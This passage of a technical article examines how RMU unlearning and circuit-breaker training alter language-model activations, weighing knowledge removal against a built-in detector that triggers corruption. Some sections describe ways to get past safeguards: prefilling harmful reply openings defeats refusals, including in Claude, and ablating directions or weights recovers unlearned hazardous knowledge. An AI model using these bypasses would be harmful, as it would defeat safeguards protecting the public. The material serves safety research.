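# Do RMU and circuit breakers work by detecting harmful content and corrupting the model's activations?

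## How RMU and circuit breakers change a model's activations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) and circuit breakers are two related methods of fine-tuning a language model (training a finished model a little further) so that it stops producing dangerous material. Both date from 2024 and come from overlapping teams around the Center for AI Safety. Ordinary safety training targets what a model writes by training it to decline harmful requests. RMU and circuit breakers instead target its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. The training pushes these numbers far from their usual values when the text is dangerous and keeps them close to those values when it isn't. The model can then still explain how bread rises, but it produces nonsense when asked how to make a virus more dangerous.

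A model trained to refuse harmful requests can usually still fulfil them, so a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past the refusal) can elicit the answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from the model, so that a jailbreak could not elicit it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to harmful output of any kind, but described the effect as interrupting the model while it responds. Researchers who later examined the insides of the trained models proposed a third explanation, that the model learns to recognise dangerous material and disrupt itself when it does, but keeps the underlying capability. Most of the evidence for deciding between these explanations comes from open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (weights, the numbers that training adjusts), which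 are small by current standards.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that much of this research relies on, has 32 layers, and its vectors have 4,096 entries each.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately, and many researchers think that much of a model's factual knowledge is stored there. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so each token has one running vector that all the layers read from and add to. Researchers call this the residual stream. "The activations at layer 7" means the values of these vectors after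 layer 7. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

All later layers read the same stream, so a change made at layer 7 reaches every layer above it. Those layers were trained on activations of a certain kind, and if the stream holds something very different, they can't process it usefully. The model then produces gibberish, partly because such a change lowers its confidence in any particular next token, as *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues) argues mathematically.

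A vector has a length (also called its norm) and a direction. The two methods differ in which of these they control.

### The RMU loss

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what its trainers want. RMU's loss uses a frozen copy of the original model, the copy being trained, and a target. Before training starts, RMU draws a random unit vector u (a vector of length 1), which stays fixed throughout the run. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling each entry of u uniformly between 0 and 1, then scaling the vector to length 1. The target is c·u, where c is a constant.

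Write h_new(x) for the activations of the model in training on a text x, at one chosen layer, and h_old(x) for those of the frozen original. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \, \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \; + \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \, \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2$$

where 𝔼 stands for an average over texts. The first term covers the forget set, the dangerous text. It is the squared distance between each token's activations and the target, so it shrinks as the activations approach c·u. The second term covers the retain set, the harmless text, and is the squared distance between the new activations and the old ones. It is zero as long as nothing has changed. The constant α sets how much the second term counts against the first.

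Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. Take u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and c = 10, so that the target is (6, 8). If a token from the forget set has the activation (1, 2), its loss is (1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 25 + 36 = 61. If training moves the activation to (5, 7), the loss falls to 2. Now suppose a token from the retain set also starts at (1, 2), and training shifts it to (1.1, 2). The squared distance is only 0.01, but the retain loss is multiplied by α, which Li and colleagues set to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, the smallest model in the original experiments. With that weight, this small shift on harmless text adds 0.01 × 1,200 = 12 to the loss.

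RMU uses the same target for every token in the forget set, whatever the text is about, so the target carries no information about the question. (The released version of Zephyr has two targets, one for biology and one for cybersecurity.) The target doesn't represent ignorance either, although the first version of the method, called CUT, was designed so that it would. CUT took the model's activations on a prompt of the form "You are a novice at" some topic, subtracted its activations on "You are an expert at" the same topic, and pushed the activations on hazardous text along the difference, to give the model a beginner's grasp of bioterrorism. Further experiments showed that the direction contributed nothing and that the effect came from making the activations longer. Li and colleagues replaced the difference with a random vector of the same length, got the same performance, and renamed the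 method.

The training changes only a small part of the network. The loss is computed at a single layer ℓ, which is 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and 15 for Yi-34B. Only the MLPs in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ are updated, on the grounds that MLPs encode knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024), an informal research note, reports from the code that training changes only the weights that write an MLP's output to the residual stream, not the weights that read its input. Training takes a few hundred updates. The constant c was 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the other two models, so the right target size depends heavily on the model.

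For the biology forget set, Li and colleagues collected the papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, that had served as sources for their test questions. For the cybersecurity forget set, they searched the code-hosting site GitHub for terms from offensive hacking and had another language model keep only the most relevant passages. For the retain set, they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also built two matching sets of harmless text, on general biology and general computing, but didn't train on them because RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set. Training on closely related text risked teaching the model back what it was supposed to lose.

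This makes the training task easier than it sounds, because a virology paper and a Wikipedia article differ in vocabulary, sentence length, layout and subject as well as danger. Still, Li and colleagues' measurements on Yi-34B suggest that the effect is somewhat selective. After about 200 updates, the length of the activations rose sharply on hazardous text but stayed close to its original values on ordinary biology and computing text that wasn't used in training.

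### The representation rerouting loss

"Circuit breakers" refers to a family of methods that, according to Zou and colleagues, can use RMU's loss. Their main method is representation rerouting (RR). They found RMU's fixed target awkward to use because c needs extensive tuning. In their tests, the RMU loss failed to converge with Llama-3-8B, and with Mistral-7B it converged but reduced the model's conversational ability more than RR did. RR therefore has no target vector and only requires that the activations on harmful text no longer point in their original direction.

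The measure for this is cosine similarity, the product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles (are orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss on harmful text is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}} = \text{ReLU}\!\left( \frac{h_{\text{old}} \cdot h_{\text{new}}}{\lVert h_{\text{old}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{new}} \rVert} \right)$$

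ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. So the loss reaches its minimum once the new activations are orthogonal to the old ones, and pushing them further, towards the opposite direction, doesn't lower it.

Suppose again that activations have two dimensions, and that the original activation on some harmful text is (3, 4). If the model in training has (4, 3), the product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the loss is 24/25 = 0.96. The vectors are still nearly parallel, as they would be early in training. If the new activation is (−4, 3), the product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the loss is 0. The vector (−8, 6) also gives a loss of 0, because the loss doesn't depend on length. Zou and colleagues observed that the activations often grew much longer once the circuit breaker took effect, although the loss doesn't reward greater length.

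In two dimensions, only two directions are at right angles to a given vector, but in 4,096 dimensions there are vastly more. The RR loss doesn't specify which of them the activations should take, so training determines it. A model could reach zero loss by pointing the activations for all harmful text in one direction, as RMU does, or by using different directions for different texts.

For harmless text RR has a retain term much like RMU's, the distance between new and old activations, though plain and not squared. The weights on the two terms shift as training proceeds. At step t out of T, with a constant λ,

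$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}} + \lambda\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

For Llama-3-8B, λ is 10 and T is 150. At the start, the rerouting term has a weight of 10 and the retain term almost none. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training therefore starts by changing the activations on harmful text, with little to protect the rest of the model's behaviour, and gradually puts more weight on preserving its behaviour on harmless text.

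RR changes deeper layers of the network than RMU does. Its loss applies at layers 10 and 20, and training adds LoRA adapters to every linear layer from 0 to 20. A LoRA adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a larger weight matrix, which stays frozen. Zou and colleagues chose LoRA because it was more stable and preserved ordinary abilities better. Training takes about 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

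### What goes into RR's two datasets

RMU's forget set consists of documents, while RR's consists of conversations. Zou and colleagues call RR's forget set the circuit breaker set. To build it, they had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and harmful replies across many categories. They then removed any example whose wording was too close to the benchmark they planned to test on.

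When a model already refuses harmful requests, its activations on such a request are likely to be those of a model about to decline. Scrambling them would break the refusal without affecting the model's ability to produce the harmful answer. The training examples therefore omit the request and keep the harmful reply, so that the model is already in the middle of a harmful answer when the loss applies.

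The retain set combines ordinary conversations from UltraChat with harmless requests from XSTest that look alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. For Llama-3-8B, it also includes examples of the model refusing harmful requests, without which its general abilities suffered. These refusals set RR apart from RMU. RR is trained to preserve activations when a harmful request is followed by a refusal and to change them when the model gives a harmful answer, so the subject alone can't determine which happens. This is consistent with a mechanism that responds to what the model is producing rather than what the user asked. The separation isn't clean, though, because when an example in the circuit breaker set includes the user's request, the rerouting loss applies to the request as well as the reply.

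### What the trained models write

Arditi and Chughtai questioned Zephyr-7B before and after RMU. One question was how Thumb mode, a compact instruction set for the ARM processors found in most phones, affects the development of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. The original model's answer began sensibly with "The Thumb mode in ARM architecture is a 16-bit instruction set". The RMU model's answer began "Some, such as as in U, that is to be a after,100 percent", followed by line breaks and the occasional "The". A general question about how a chip works was enough to produce this output when it contained the word "exploits".

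A broken reply from an RR model looks similar. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) gave the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B plainly harmful requests, without any attempt at a jailbreak. Asked for a blog post in favour of self-harm, the model wrote "I am a harm. It that very extremely extremely extremely. terribly incredibly." Soon after that, it was repeating the code for a kind of blank space. It gave short, polite refusals in normal English to four other requests printed alongside this one. With RR, then, the gibberish is a backup to the refusals that the model already had, and a user may never see it. RMU had no such refusal to back up on the Thumb question, because the original Zephyr had answered it.

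### The benchmarks and RMU's first results

Three benchmarks recur in the research on both methods. One is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge that precedes, is closely related to, or is a component of hazardous knowledge, but that wouldn't by itself let someone build a weapon. They removed questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Researchers still use WMDP as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, for instance in *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can learn to resist training.

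MMLU also uses multiple-choice questions with four options, but it covers general knowledge in 57 subjects, from law to college biology. It shows how much other knowledge a model loses when its WMDP score falls. HarmBench measures behaviour instead of knowledge. It combines harmful requests with a range of attacks for getting models to comply, and a classifier judges whether each reply complies. Zou and colleagues used HarmBench for their main results, in which RR sharply reduced compliance under attacks absent from its training. They used MMLU to check for lost general knowledge, and Llama-3-8B's score fell from 65.6% to 65.0%.

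Li and colleagues reported the following scores, in percent, before and after RMU training. They trained against only the biology and cybersecurity material because they weren't sure removing chemistry knowledge would be worth the damage to the model.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
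| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores in the two targeted subjects fell most of the way to chance, while MMLU fell by one or two points. This was a large improvement in early 2024. Li and colleagues tried three older unlearning methods on Zephyr. The one that lowered the biology score most brought it only to 43.8%, and it lowered MMLU by seven points.

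The MMLU average hides large losses in some subjects after RMU. Zephyr kept most of its accuracy in college biology (68.1% before, 63.2% after) and nearly all of it in college computer science (50% before, 49% after). But its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, about what random guessing would score, and from 65% to 45% in computer security. The questions in both subjects are introductory and not hazardous. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the retain set, because Wikipedia articles contain too little information to teach the model the boundary between harmless and hazardous virology.

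A low WMDP score also can't show whether a model has lost the relevant facts or still has them but its later layers are processing noise. The test counts the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer, so either model will score about 25%. Li and colleagues interpret their results as removal of knowledge, but Dang, Hoang and colleagues think that methods like RMU hide the target knowledge rather than erase it. In a comment on Arditi and Chughtai's note, one of RMU's authors was no longer sure whether the method should count as unlearning or as a more robust form of refusal.

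We can't tell from the losses alone whether RMU and circuit breakers work by detecting harmful content and corrupting the model's activations. Each loss uses two sets of example texts and a measure of distance or angle, and training can make any change to the weights that lowers the loss. Neither loss specifies how the model should distinguish the two kinds of text or what should happen to its knowledge of the harmful content.

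## The view that training adds a detector that switches corruption on

The detector account holds that fine-tuning trains the model to detect hazardous content and corrupt its own activations in response, while the knowledge stays in the weights. Arditi and Chughtai's note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, puts this most simply, saying that RMU injects a large random vector into the residual stream in hazardous contexts and otherwise does nothing. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) liken RMU to a step function. They say the model is highly sensitive to keywords and, once it detects a hazardous concept, distorts the activations of every later token in the prompt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it contested whether current unlearning methods truly remove knowledge from a model's weights,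 and cites Arditi and Chughtai's note among the grounds for doubt.

The case for the detector account has three premises: that the loss rewards a switch, that a switch is easier to learn than forgetting, and that a trained model's activations match what a switch would produce.

### What the losses reward

Take a function s(x) that equals 1 on every text in the forget set and 0 on every text in the retain set. Now imagine a model whose activations at RMU's chosen layer are

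$$h_{\text{new}}(x) = h_{\text{old}}(x) + s(x)\,\bigl(c\,u - h_{\text{old}}(x)\bigr)$$

On forget text, the old activations cancel out and leave c·u, so the first term of the loss is zero. On retain text, the activations don't change, so the second term is also zero. This solution therefore minimizes the loss while leaving all of the model's knowledge in place. Similarly, a model can bring both terms of the RR loss to zero by replacing the old activation vector with one at right angles to it whenever s(x) = 1.

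Neither loss rewards forgetting, though either method may cause it as a by-product. A copy of Zephyr that had lost every fact about viruses and nothing else would still process a virology paper as English prose with a certain grammar and layout, so its activations would stay close to the original ones and far from c·u. In the two-entry example used earlier, the original activation (1, 2) had a loss of 61 against the target (6, 8). If the copy's activation were (1.2, 1.7), its loss would be 4.8² + 6.3² ≈ 62.7, slightly worse than that of the model that still has the knowledge. RR would penalise the copy almost as heavily as the model before RR training, because the copy's activations would still point in nearly the same direction.

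However, the loss constrains s(x) only on the training texts, so a function that responds to technical vocabulary could satisfy it as well as one that responds to danger. On texts unlike either training set, s(x) could take any value, including one between 0 and 1. Training also changes the weights in many small steps, and it may damage knowledge along the way even if the final solution didn't require any damage.

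### Why a switch may be easier to learn than forgetting

A model's activations probably contain the information needed to detect harmful content before RMU or RR training starts. Researchers can test for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and turns it into a probability. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained probes for harmfulness on 3,600 samples and tested them on 400 others. Their accuracy was 76% in the shallowest layers and up to 93% in later ones. *SafeDepth* (2026) also found that harmful intent was readable at intermediate layers, and showed that a model can carry this information without acting on it. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though the probe at layer 20 had classified the prompt as dangerous. In such cases, fine-tuning wouldn't need to teach the model to recognise harm, only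 to make it act on that information.

Finding information with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses it. RMU also acts early in the network, at layer 7 in Zephyr, where *NeuroBreak*'s figures suggest that harmfulness is harder to detect. This may matter less than it seems, because RMU's forget set consists of documents on particular subjects, and virology vocabulary is presumably easier to detect than harmful intent.

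Forgetting, on the other hand, is likely to damage other features, because a model stores more features than it has dimensions and their directions overlap. Suppose feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.8, 0.6). Deleting everything along B's direction turns A into (0.36, −0.48), so a later layer that reads A along (1, 0) gets only 36% of the original signal. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies this problem in a small artificial model trained to stop reporting attribute B while continuing to report A. A linear edit that removes B's direction also removes A's. A nonlinear output can suppress B while preserving A, in which case the hidden representation of B may survive. Language models are far more complicated, but RMU and RR also train them to change their response to one kind of text and leave the rest alone.

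The form of RMU's loss supports the same conclusion. Its gradient, which determines how training changes an activation h, is proportional to h − c·u. It therefore depends only on the difference between the activation and its target, c·u, and has no term for any particular fact. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) observes that this gradient is large along the principal directions, those in which activations vary most from text to text, and argues that changes made there are easy to reverse. It proposes removing these directions from the activations before computing the loss.

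Łucki and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for the drop in hazardous knowledge. For RMU they found a set that makes up 0.9% of the model, and deleting it raised accuracy on WMDP by at least ten points. The set is small partly because RMU updates only one weight matrix in each of three layers. But it's hard to see how deleting weights could bring back knowledge that training had erased. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) offers a related explanation based on "inhibitors". Training a model to forget task A while keeping task B activates an inhibitor that suppresses A, and relearning can deactivate it. The inhibitor is an explanatory device with no known location in the network.

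All this makes the second premise plausible but doesn't test it. A proper test would compare how much training one model needs to learn a switch with how much it needs to really forget, for the same loss of general ability.

### Inside Zephyr-7B

Arditi and Chughtai ran a handful of hazardous prompts through the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU version and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The two models' activations match until the start of layer 8, where their cosine similarity drops sharply and the norm of the RMU model's activations becomes much larger.

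A shift at the start of layer 8 is expected, because that is the output of layer 7, where RMU's loss applies. Training doesn't change layers 0 to 4, so their activations can't differ. The activations could have shifted at layers 5 and 6, but most of the shift appears only after layer 7, so it looks like a sudden injection of noise rather than a gradual drift.

This measurement gives the detector account limited support. Training pushed the activations at that point towards a long vector, and the measurement mostly confirms that this worked. It also shows that the effect carries over from the research papers and code in the forget set to short questions. But every prompt in the comparison was hazardous, so it doesn't show which feature of the prompts triggered the change. The two plots would also look the same if the model had lost its knowledge as well as receiving the noise.

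Arditi and Chughtai also suggested how the switch might work. Each neuron in an MLP has input weights, which determine how strongly it fires on a given vector, and output weights, which form the vector it adds to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes the input weights as "readers" of the stream and the output weights as the "writer". RMU changes only the output weights, so Arditi and Chughtai hypothesise that neurons which already fired on dangerous text keep firing on it, but that training shifts their output towards the random vector.

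Suppose a neuron with output vector (0.1, 0.2) fires with strength 2 on a virology paper and 0 on a bread recipe. Before training, it adds (0.2, 0.4) to the stream on the paper and nothing on the recipe. If training changes the output vector to (3, 4), the neuron adds (6, 8) on the paper, which is the target in the earlier example, and still adds nothing on the recipe. If the neuron instead fired with strength 0.1 on the recipe, the same change would shift the recipe's activation by (0.29, 0.38), a squared distance of about 0.23. With RMU's weight of 1,200 on the retain term, this would add about 274 to the loss. Training should therefore favour neurons that fire on dangerous text and almost never on Wikipedia.

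If the hypothesis is right, "adding a detector" is a loose description of RMU. In the first of the three layers it trains, no neuron can start responding to anything new, so RMU would be rewiring detectors the model already had. Neurons in the next two layers are different because training may have altered their input. RR is less constrained than RMU because its adapters change every linear layer up to layer 20, including the input weights.

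The hypothesis also implies that training removes some knowledge. The neurons presumably did something useful on dangerous text before training, and changing their output overwrites that contribution. Arditi and Chughtai proposed the hypothesis to explain why cancelling the noise restored only part of the lost accuracy. Their preliminary experiments to test it more directly were inconclusive, so it remains a guess that fits what they knew about the training code.

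### Unlearning as a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a trigger, such as an odd phrase, in some of the training examples and gives them all the same false label. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and then it produces that label. In their paper on random perturbations, Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning methods accidentally create a backdoor in the same way. In their analogy, the forget set is the poisoned data, its tokens (which they call forget-tokens) are the triggers, the random vector c·u is the target label, and the retain set is the clean data that preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

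Formally, a backdoor attack has a function T that puts the trigger into an input and a function Ω that assigns the false label. In an ordinary attack T adds a pattern. In unlearning nobody adds anything, so T is the identity, T(z) = z, and the dangerous text serves as its own trigger. Ω replaces the original activation with c·u. A model trained on these pairs should return

$$f(z_{\text{retain}}) = z_{\text{retain}}^{\text{old}}, \qquad f(z_{\text{forget}}) = c\,u$$

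This formulation is RMU's loss in other notation, so it isn't by itself evidence for the detector account. It is useful for the predictions it leads to, most importantly that a backdoor will fire wherever its trigger appears, even in the middle of a harmless question. But it doesn't identify the trigger. Because T is the identity, the trigger could be any feature that distinguishes the forget set, whether a single word, a combination of words or the subject.

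If the trigger and the target are separate parts, it should be possible to replace the target and keep the rest. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar experiment, which keeps a two-part loss like RMU's but moves the activations on forget text along a direction that represents a chosen concept instead of a random one. The trained models lost the knowledge they were trained to forget, kept their general knowledge, and took on behaviours that matched the concept. This fits the backdoor view, because the model's behaviour after the redirection depends on the target that the trainers picked.

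Dang and colleagues support their framework with a theorem about harmless questions that happen to contain a forget-token. Call the activations on the clean question z and those on the question with the token z + ε. The theorem assumes that ε is small and random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance η in every direction. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each entry of z changes slightly. For small shifts the change in the output is then approximately Jᵀε, and since a linear function of a normal variable is also normal,

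$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta\, J^{\top} J)$$

In one dimension, if the output moves by 3 for every unit of change in z and ε has a variance of 0.01, the output's shift has a variance of 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. This variance increases with both the noise in the activations and the output's sensitivity to them.

The theorem assumes that forget-tokens disturb the activations, so it can't show that they do. The proof also uses nothing specific to unlearning, so the same formula would hold for the original model, or for any smooth function with a little noise on its input. The theorem therefore can't establish that the model has learned a trigger or that it has kept its knowledge.

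The assumption is also in tension with the backdoor picture. A backdoor that sends activations to c·u moves them a long way in one fixed direction, while ε is small and has no preferred direction. In an earlier paper on steering latent representations, Dang and colleagues assumed something much closer to the backdoor picture, that a well-unlearned model moves every token of a forget text to c·u. Both assumptions could be roughly true if a single forget-token in a harmless question activates the backdoor only weakly, but even then the shift should lean towards u.

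To check the assumption, Dang and colleagues plotted the shifts at layer 7 along their first two principal components and found clouds that looked roughly normal and centred near zero. This is weak evidence because it covers only two of 4,096 directions. Standard principal component analysis also subtracts the average shift before plotting, which would centre the cloud at zero whatever the true average was. A better argument is that accuracy on general questions containing a forget-token fell as they increased c, the length of the target. But the detector account would lead us to expect this even without the theorem, because a longer vector does more damage each time the trigger fires.

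### Systems with an explicit detector

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECO, a useful comparison for RMU because it was deliberately built from a detector and a source of noise. ECO leaves the main model's weights unchanged and uses a separate, much smaller language model to estimate the probability that each prompt concerns the forbidden subject. If that probability exceeds a set threshold, ECO adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the main model's first layer. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the main model as usual.

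Liu and colleagues chose the threshold on separate examples to keep false positives and false negatives low. They tuned the strength of the noise on Zephyr-7B with 100 synthetic questions, aiming for chance-level scores. They then used the same strength for every other model, the largest of which had 236 billion parameters. The type of noise made little difference. They used noise rather than a canned refusal, which would have been simpler, because they wanted the system to behave like a model that had never seen the material, and such a model wouldn't answer with a template.

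Their results for Zephyr-7B, in percent:

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.2 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| RMU | 29.7 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| ECO | 24.7 | 24.4 | 58.9 |

ECO removes no knowledge from the model, yet it outperforms RMU in every column of the results table. A detector that triggers noise is therefore enough to produce the low WMDP scores that RMU's designers took as a sign of removed knowledge, though that doesn't mean RMU works this way.

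The comparison also shows that the quality of the detector matters a great deal. In another test, Liu and colleagues tried to make Zephyr unlearn economics, law and physics while keeping the neighbouring subjects of econometrics, jurisprudence and mathematics. Both methods reduced accuracy in the first group to about chance. RMU also halved accuracy in jurisprudence, from 74.1% to 37.0%, while ECO left accuracy in all three neighbouring subjects unchanged.

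Two other systems fall between ECO and RMU. *GUARD* (2025) also uses a separate classifier, but feeds it the main model's activations, averaged over the prompt at the second-to-last layer. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) puts both the detector and the corruption inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that splits activations into many features, each of which tends to be active on a narrow kind of text. When a chosen feature is active, the method sets it to a large negative value, which adds a large vector to the residual stream. In further tests, the trigger stayed the same but the vector was replaced with a random feature's vector. This made unlearning much worse in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, but made no difference in another test. RMU's designers found that any random direction worked, but the Gemma result suggests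 that this may not hold for every model or method.

A detector that RMU or RR built into a model would share ECO's basic weakness, because the capability would remain and the defence would work only as well as the detector recognised harmful content. Łucki and colleagues do not consider ECO unlearning for this reason. They regard it as a safety filter whose noise merely disguises a refusal, and they point out that an attacker could target the small classifier and ignore the large model behind it. In the discussion under Arditi and Chughtai's note, one of the two described refusal as an implicit classifier in front of an intact capability, and unlearning as an attempt to interfere with the capability itself. If the detector account is right, much of RMU's effect should be classed as refusal.

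A built-in detector would lack several things that make ECO easy to manage. ECO's classifier outputs a probability, so an operator can measure its errors and adjust the threshold. Any threshold in RMU is an unplanned result of the training texts and the constants c and α, and there is no single number for an operator to read. ECO's classifier learned from examples labelled for the purpose, while RMU could learn only from the differences between research papers and Wikipedia. An operator can also restore the original model by switching ECO off, whereas RMU and RR alter the weights and may do other damage. A built-in detector has advantages too. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out a separate classifier but not a change to the weights. A built-in detector can also respond to each new token, including those the model writes, while ECO checks the prompt before the model starts.

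### Predictions that experiments could contradict

If the knowledge is intact, cancelling the noise should restore correct answers as well as fluent English. If the model became fluent but its WMDP scores stayed near 25%, that would be strong evidence against the detector account and for the removal account, which holds that training destroys at least part of the capability. Łucki and colleagues recovered all of the lost biology accuracy by removing a direction at each layer, while Arditi and Chughtai recovered only part of it with a simpler version of this method. Partial recovery is harder to interpret because the neuron hypothesis predicts both a switch and some real loss of capability.

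If training adds a detector, the model should stay coherent on text that lacks the features the detector responds to. A question without those features should get the original model's answer, even if it needs the same fact as a question that triggers the detector. That result would be strong evidence for this view, because the model can't supply a fact it no longer has. A failure would be less informative, because the knowledge might be gone, or the detector might respond to meaning, in which case no rewording that preserved the question would avoid it.

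If training adds a detector, the model should do worse on harmless text that contains the features that trigger it. The removal account also predicts collateral damage, but only on related subjects. A model that has lost virology might struggle with a question about vaccines, but not with one about the nerves of the face. Questions on unrelated subjects that happen to contain a hazardous term therefore help distinguish the two accounts, and Dang and colleagues found that RMU models do lose accuracy on them.

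Finally, the detector account predicts that text before the trigger should be unaffected. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a trigger at the fiftieth token can't affect the first 49. If the trigger appears partway through a reply, the model will already have written everything before it with normal activations, whereas a model that had lost a fact would lack it from the first word. The interruption account, the view that training breaks the process of producing harmful output whatever request led to it, also predicts a normal beginning. To tell these two accounts apart, we need to know whether a request can set off the corruption before the model has written anything.

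## The view that circuit breakers interrupt harmful generation

On the interruption account, what the model is writing triggers the circuit breaker. According to Zou and colleagues, a harmful request leads a safety-trained model into refusal states, patterns of activation from which it writes an apology. The harmful states, from which it would write the dangerous answer, still exist, and a jailbreak that bypasses the refusal can reach them. RR acts on the harmful states themselves, so a model that enters one should stop writing a coherent answer, however it got there.

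Zou and colleagues hold that the representation behind a harmful answer is independent of the attack that elicited it. On this view, defenders don't have to anticipate the endless ways attackers can disguise a request, and training only has to cover a "well defined set" of harmful outputs. Zou and colleagues contrast this with the binary classification problem of detecting whether an attack is present.

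Proponents of this view also point out that a model writes in many steps, and that an attacker has to keep control of all of them. If a mechanism had a 2% chance of interrupting a harmful reply at each token, the reply would survive 20 tokens about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), but it would survive 200 tokens less than 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). A check on the request runs only once. However, the calculation treats the tokens as independent, and they aren't, because they all follow the same conversation. If the context keeps the mechanism from firing at one token, it may well do so at the next 199.

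The argument holds only if refusal is separate from the process that writes harmful answers, and if that process looks the same inside the model whatever prompted it. The evidence is good for the first premise and mixed for the second.

### Refusal as a state that attacks can bypass

Refusal training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gave safety-trained models the opening tokens of a harmful answer and let them continue. As the supplied opening got longer, the likelihood of a harmful continuation rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

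*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains why this happens even though the training examples are complete refusals. Once a reply begins with an apology, the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later tokens. Suppose that before training, the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1% and a word after the apology 99%. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. It is about 4.6 for the first word and 0.01 for the later one, so nearly all the pressure to change is on the start of the reply.

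Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined the internals of four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) during this kind of attack. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting the model's response with words of agreement cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe for harmfulness still scored the requests that the model now answered at 0.975, compared with 0.966 for requests it had refused without the attack and 0.055 for harmless ones. The scores stayed high partly because the opening comes after the request, so it can't change activations that the model has already computed. But the result still shows that the model answered requests it had represented as harmful.

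Kwon also restored some refusals by shifting the reply's activations along the direction that represents harm. Doing this over the first half of the reply raised the refusal rate to 42%, about as much as doing it throughout. Doing it over the second half raised the rate to only 6%, even at double strength. So whether the model refuses seems to depend on the early part of the reply, and after that the model mostly continues the existing text.

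Larger models also have this weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that supplying the first 100 to 200 tokens of a reply was enough to get harmful continuations from Anthropic's Claude. The paper's proposed method brought refusals back above 95%, which suggests that a model deep in a harmful reply still has the information it needs to stop.

### What RR's data and loss contribute

Two choices in RR's training data follow from this view. The data includes harmful replies without their requests, and the retain set for Llama-3-8B includes refusals. Zou and colleagues tested both choices by leaving them out and measuring attack success. This is the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, averaged over five attacks and a plain request.

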